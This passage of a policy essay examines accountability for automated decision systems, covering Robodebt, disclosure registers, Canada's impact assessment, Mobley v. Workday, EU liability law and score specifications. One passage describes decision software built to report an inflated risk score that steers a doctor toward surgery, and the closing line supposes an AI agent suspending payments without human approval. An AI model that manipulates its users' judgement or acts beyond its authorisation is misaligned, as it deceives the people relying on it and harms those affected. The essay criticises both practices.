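The system wrongly treated annual income as if people earned it evenly across the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was 13 × A$1,200 = A$15,600, which averages A$600 over 26 fortnights, so the system treated her as earning A$600 a fortnight while on benefits, when she had earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$150 for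 each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$1,950 in total. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income barely changes, and many people claim benefits because their income has just changed.

Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier. The government had simplified its own calculation and left them the harder work of checking it.

According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The measure was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

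Officials and ministers could have stopped the scheme years earlier. The New Daily (2023) reports that the inquiry heard evidence that bureaucrats ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* also accuses ministers of dismissing warnings for almost five years, although that statement comes from a government formed by the rival party.

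Tribunal members began ruling against averaged debts in individual cases in 2017. The department neither appealed these rulings nor changed the scheme, and because the decisions weren't published, other recipients couldn't rely on them. The right to challenge a decision worked as intended for a few people, but the rule kept producing debts for everyone else. The scheme ended only after a Federal Court case in 2019.

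The state recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. Other counts are higher, such as the prime minister's figure of more than 500,000 victims. One likely reason is that many people received a demand but never paid it. According to an overview of the inquiry by APRA (2024), the Australian financial regulator, the government cancelled all debts based on averaging, and the prime minister apologised in June 2020.

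A class action settlement later that year was worth A$1.2 billion, but most of this was refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people. The Royal Commission's evidence of what officials had known later led lawyers to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Sanctions were late and mild. The Commission's report had a sealed chapter that referred individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. A separate process found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken the service's code of conduct, but the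 most senior had already left their posts.

Taxpayers funded the compensation in both countries. That is usually the only way to raise enough money, but the people who ran the system then lose little by letting it continue. A large compensation bill may still deter a government if it arrives while the same ministers are in office.

### Systems that nobody discloses

A person can't ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about. A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report each year on any "high-risk automated decision systems", meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The agencies reported none in 2025. In June 2026 they reported six, including software to predict whether prisoners will reoffend and to judge whether unemployment claims are fraudulent, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*.

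Most of the change was in the reporting. The corrections department had already used COMPAS for at least a decade, and the employment department's fraud detection had paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. The state's technology department said it found more systems in 2026 because it met with agencies and questioned them instead of just accepting their answers. A legislature that wants an accurate register should therefore pay someone to question agencies in this way.

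Federal agencies in the United States also classify their own systems. The Department of Health and Human Services listed nearly 450 uses of AI for 2025 and marked only two as "high impact", neither of which was in use yet, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Homeland Security marked 23% of its uses as high impact, Justice 36% and Veterans Affairs 59%.

Uses labelled high impact need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and, where appropriate, human review and a chance to appeal. A use counts as high impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. The department's Administration for Children and Families, which is also funding the child welfare pilots, used this wording to take a Palantir system off the high-impact list. The system pulls information about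 separated parents from border agency notices, and the Administration says the system only extracts data. That may be correct, but a wrong entry about a parent could still affect a child. A planned tool to make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays isn't marked as high impact either.

FedScoop couldn't establish that the department had misclassified anything, and the department didn't answer its questions. Outsiders would need to know the reasons for each exemption, and someone would need the authority to overrule it.

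Trade secrecy hides private systems in much the same way. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it one of the central obstacles to accountability and proposes protecting whistleblowers, among other remedies. Insiders often know about problems first, as Palmen's memo shows. But she was free to warn her superiors, and her warning changed nothing, so the protection has to cover telling someone outside the organisation.

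### Canada's impact levels

Canada requires more disclosure than either American scheme. Before a federal department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it has to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The questionnaire adds up weighted answers and assigns one of four levels:

| Level | Expected impact |
|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible |
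| II | Moderate, and likely to be reversible |
| III | High, and difficult to reverse |
| IV | Very high, and irreversible |

The level determines the safeguards. At levels III and IV, for example, a human has to make the final decision.

Departments can lower a system's risk score by describing precautions. If their answers on mitigation earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool reduces the score by 15%. A system with a raw score of 58%, which is level III, then scores 49%, which is level II, and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Rewarding precautions makes sense, but a department shouldn't be able to remove the human decision-maker by promising other precautions.

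*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies how well this works for people who apply to visit Canada. The immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications into tiers and to approve some applicants' eligibility automatically. The assessment puts the software at level II and states that only officers can refuse an applicant, and that officers don't see the system's rules or analysis.

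The department answered 65 questions about risk, only nine of which required more than a short reply. It described bias tests, audit trails and logs of overrides, but repeatedly noted that many of these materials are not public. In a separate review, the National Research Council praised the model, a decision tree, for being easy to understand. Applicants can't see the tree, so its simplicity helps the department and its reviewers much more than it helps applicants.

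The researchers also collected 3,227 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit. About 5% clearly concerned these visas. One post described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a stop of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stop, and an officer refused him for insufficient funds. Other applicants compared refusal letters, bank balances and waiting times to guess what the department wanted.

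This is useful evidence that applicants lack an explanation, but it is weaker evidence against the software. Reddit users aren't typical applicants, and the department says the officers who refused applications hadn't seen the algorithm's analysis. The software could still affect how long people wait. The assessment rates the software's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but one woman in the study needed her parents' help before her baby was due in November, so a slow decision could have harmed her as much as a refusal.

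Public registers let people ask questions, but to get an answer, an applicant would also need to know which tier her application was in and whether that had delayed it.

### Suing the developer

American employers are liable if they discriminate through software. The court in *Mobley v. Workday* is considering whether the software's supplier is liable too.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

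Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the laws covered only employers and employment agencies. In July 2024 Judge Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, let the case continue. Her reasoning went as follows:

1. The federal laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Courts elsewhere have held an agent liable when an employer handed over a function that employers traditionally perform.
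3. Rejecting applicants, or moving them on to an interview, is such a function.
4. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to Workday's tools, which recommend some candidates and reject others rather than mechanically applying each employer's criteria.

Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical. A vendor secretly builds a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it unknowingly. The employers aren't liable for intentional discrimination, because they didn't intend to discriminate. If the vendor isn't covered either, nobody is liable for it. Lin held that Congress had closed that gap by including agents in the definition of "employer".

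The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. At that stage, judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate and rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. She allowed the claim of disparate impact, which alleges that the tools put some groups at a disadvantage regardless of intent, to proceed.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In June 2026 she also allowed applicants outside California to pursue claims under that state's law, according to Insurance Journal's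 *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday really acted as an agent.

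In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that customers choose which features to switch on, that the employers' own recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

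The last point is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants were rejected at each kind of employer. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, and Workday says this is because the data it handed over doesn't include applicants' ages. A developer is therefore in a stronger position in court if it keeps no record of age or of whom its software scored. The law could remove that advantage by requiring the records, or by presuming that the software scored an applicant whenever the employer had switched it on.

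Few other cases exist, possibly because many applicants don't know employers use such software, as experts suggest in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report. Even if Mobley wins, the agency theory wouldn't directly help a parent whom a child welfare tool scored too high, because it comes from employment law.

### European liability law

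In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing over harm that someone had negligently caused with AI. It would have let courts order developers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments.

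The new Product Liability Directive has passed and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order disclosure and, in technically complex cases, may presume the defect or the causal link.

Its main limit is that it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use for work. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

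| What a faulty score leads to | Could the developer be liable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A hospital overlooks a patient, whose illness gets worse | Yes |
| An agency stops a benefit, and the claimant develops a diagnosed depression | Possibly |
| An agency stops a benefit, and the claimant falls behind on rent | No |
| A lender refuses a loan or charges more for it | No |
| An employer rejects an applicant because of a biased score | No |

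Most of the people in this table would have to look elsewhere for a remedy. Discrimination law may help the job applicant. The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but only for breaches of data protection rules. The Bayreuth court used this provision against SCHUFA. The AI Act provides for large fines but no right to damages. A claimant who loses her flat because an accurate-looking score was wrong may therefore be able to get an explanation and complain to a regulator, without anyone having to cover her rent arrears.

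One argument for excluding economic loss from liability is that software can affect millions of people, and unlimited liability for every bad loan decision might drive out small developers or make insurance unaffordable. A capped payment for each benefit wrongly stopped or service wrongly refused would address most of that concern.

### A specification for every score

It is hard to hold anyone to a promise about a score if nobody has said what the score means. Cen and colleagues propose that each AI decision tool come with a specification, like the instructions and warnings supplied with an electrical appliance. It would state what the inputs and outputs are and what they mean, where the training data came from, and the system's main parts and objective. The developer would also have to alert users to every update.

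For the child welfare tool in the Colorado trial, part of it might read:

- Scores run from 1 to 20. About 48 of every 100 children with a score of 20 were later removed from home.
- The score predicts removal. It doesn't estimate injury, or whether an investigation would help the child.
- Only the team deciding whether to investigate should see the score.

Cen and colleagues say this would help separate the designer's liability from the user's. In the example, the developer has to explain if far fewer than 48 in 100 are removed, and the county has to explain if it gives the scores to its investigators.

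A specification would also expose a practice they warn about, altering a risk score to influence the person who uses it. Suppose a doctor tends to avoid surgery, and a patient's true risk without it is 0.7. Software designed to get the best result from the doctor and the machine together might report 0.9 to push the doctor towards operating. The doctor is then legally responsible for a decision based on the altered number. Developers should have to disclose this practice, which would be hard to defend once disclosed.

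They also suggest that hospitals might have caught the bias in the care programme software early if they had known its specification. That is less certain, because predicting cost was a common and openly defended approach, and a hospital could have read "predicts total medical costs" without realising what it meant for Black patients. The hospital would have needed a comparison of how ill patients from each group were at the same score. The proposed list doesn't include this comparison, but it should.

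Developers could also abuse the specification by making it long and filling it with warnings. A company could then say that it had told the county about every problem, shifting the blame to an official who never had time to read the document. The agency should therefore have to confirm that it has tested the main claims on its own cases, and no warning should excuse a defect that the developer could have fixed. Scored people should also be able to read the specification, which is written for users, because they need to know what to dispute.

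### One wrongly stopped payment

Suppose a city buys software that checks childcare allowances and recommends what to do about each one. The developer later changes the software to count a missing payslip as zero hours worked. A nurse's employer files her payslip late. The software recommends suspending her allowance, and an official who has four minutes per case approves the suspension. The nurse can't pay the nursery, loses her child's place and misses two weeks of work. She loses €900 in allowance and €1,100 in wages.

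| Party | Explain | Face a sanction | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Why the law allows suspension before anyone contacts the parent | At elections | Fund compensation and change the rule |
| City | Why it suspended her, within days | If it skipped testing or understaffed the reviews | Restore the allowance and pay the €2,000 |
| Developer | What the update changed | If it didn't announce or test the change | Reimburse the city for errors it caused |
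| Official | What she saw and why she approved | Only if the file showed the mistake and she had time to notice | None |

If a developer's update to a city's scoring system wrongs a nurse, the city should compensate the nurse first, whoever was at fault. The nurse has no contract with the developer and can't investigate the update, while the city has a contract and the logs. The city can then recover the money from the developer if the developer hid the change. If the developer announced the change and the city ignored the notice, the city should bear the cost.

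Besides paying the nurse, the city has to search its records for everyone whose allowance it suspended over a missing payslip since March. If there were 400 of them and only 12 complained, it owes the other 388 the same correction. The tribunal rulings on Robodebt led to no such search or wider correction, because no law obliged the department to apply the rulings to anyone else.

Before the system goes live, the city should also name a manager who can switch it off and must answer staff warnings in writing, with copies to an outside auditor. An official who noticed in April that suspensions had doubled could then report it to the manager, who couldn't later say that nobody had told her.

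If an AI agent suspends payments without asking anyone, the table no longer has a row for the official. Her duty to explain should pass to the manager who gave the agent access to the payment system, because otherwise the city could avoid that duty by taking the official out of the decision.
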